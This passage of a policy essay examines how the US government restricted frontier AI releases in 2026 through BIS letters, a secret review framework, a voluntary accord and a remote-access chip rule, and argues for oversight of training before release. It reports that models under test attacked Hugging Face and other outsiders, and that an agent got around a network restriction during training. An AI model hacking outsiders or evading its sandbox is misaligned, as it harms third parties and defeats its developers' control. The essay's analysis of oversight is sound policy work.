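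"De facto licensing" describes GPT-5.6 quite well, since OpenAI waited for permission that no law required. It describes Fable less well, because Anthropic released that model without a licence and the government intervened three days later, which is closer to a product recall. Two cases are also a small basis for describing a whole system. But the threat behind them was real. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route.

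Some who disliked how the administration used this power still wanted the government to have such a power. Rozenshtein noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Anthropic repeated the point while it was switching Fable off, but asked for a statutory process that was open, fair and based on technical facts.

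Conner accepted that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. He wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He also thought Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies were small compared with what Trump had assembled.

The case for such a power is strongest when waiting is dangerous. If a model can help people break into hospitals or power stations, officials can't spend a year writing a rule first. That argument supports an emergency power with a short time limit, but not secret criteria, because the government can explain what kind of danger leads to a restriction without publishing instructions for an attack.

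The framework from the June order might have supplied such criteria, but the administration has not published it. An official said in early August that it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it by then, but that the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

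The text of the government's 2026 restrictions was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models they covered and whether they stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect Britain's testers. The text still seemed to be unpublished in early December.

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a shift from the June approach towards what Trump called "self-policing".

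The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did write one binding rule, which it announced on 15 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule covers remote access to advanced chips and servers, such as when a Chinese company rents them in a third country. It does not cover people who use a model like Fable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the rule a significant change from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau therefore now claims more authority over remote services than it did in 2023.

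The same rule formally cancels the January 2025 rule that put some model weights on the control list, so private letters remain BIS's most obvious way to restrict an American model.

### Dangers that arise before release

Requiring approval for release does not prevent harm that models cause before release. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic also disclosed several cases in which its models had hacked outsiders during tests. Some of these models were not yet available to the public, so requiring a licence to release them would not have prevented their attacks.

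Lutnick's letter would not have helped much here either, because it restricted who could have access to a model, and no foreign customer is involved when a model attacks an American company while American engineers are testing it. The June framework lets developers ask the government about a model still in development, but this is voluntary, and the 30 days of access come near the end of the process.

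Biden's order required companies to report training runs from the planning stage, but not their internal use of models. To prevent incidents like these, officials would need to know about internal tests as they happen and have the power to stop them, whether or not the model has been released or foreigners are involved. They would also need rules on isolating models during training.

After the incidents, the government went back to asking for information. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report incidents. Congress had passed no law requiring them to. The Federal Trade Commission had more power to get answers. It opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expected the agency to compel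 documents and testimony from executives. But the agency will be looking for deceptive or unfair conduct that has already happened, and its investigation can't replace regular reports on models in training.

The companies also paused some training themselves. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around a network restriction during a training run. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

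These pauses are evidence against the bleakest view of competition, that it prevents any developer from stopping. They are weaker evidence that a power to order halts is unnecessary. Both companies stopped only after their models had attacked outsiders, and politicians and the press were watching closely at the time. The companies also chose which work to stop and when to resume it. A company that had not been publicly embarrassed, or that was further behind its rivals, might have chosen differently.

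The September accord at least covers training as well as deployment. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, noted that OpenAI had also begun to let some evaluators work inside the company. If an auditor finds that a model in training is dangerous, a committee of the company's own board is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed.
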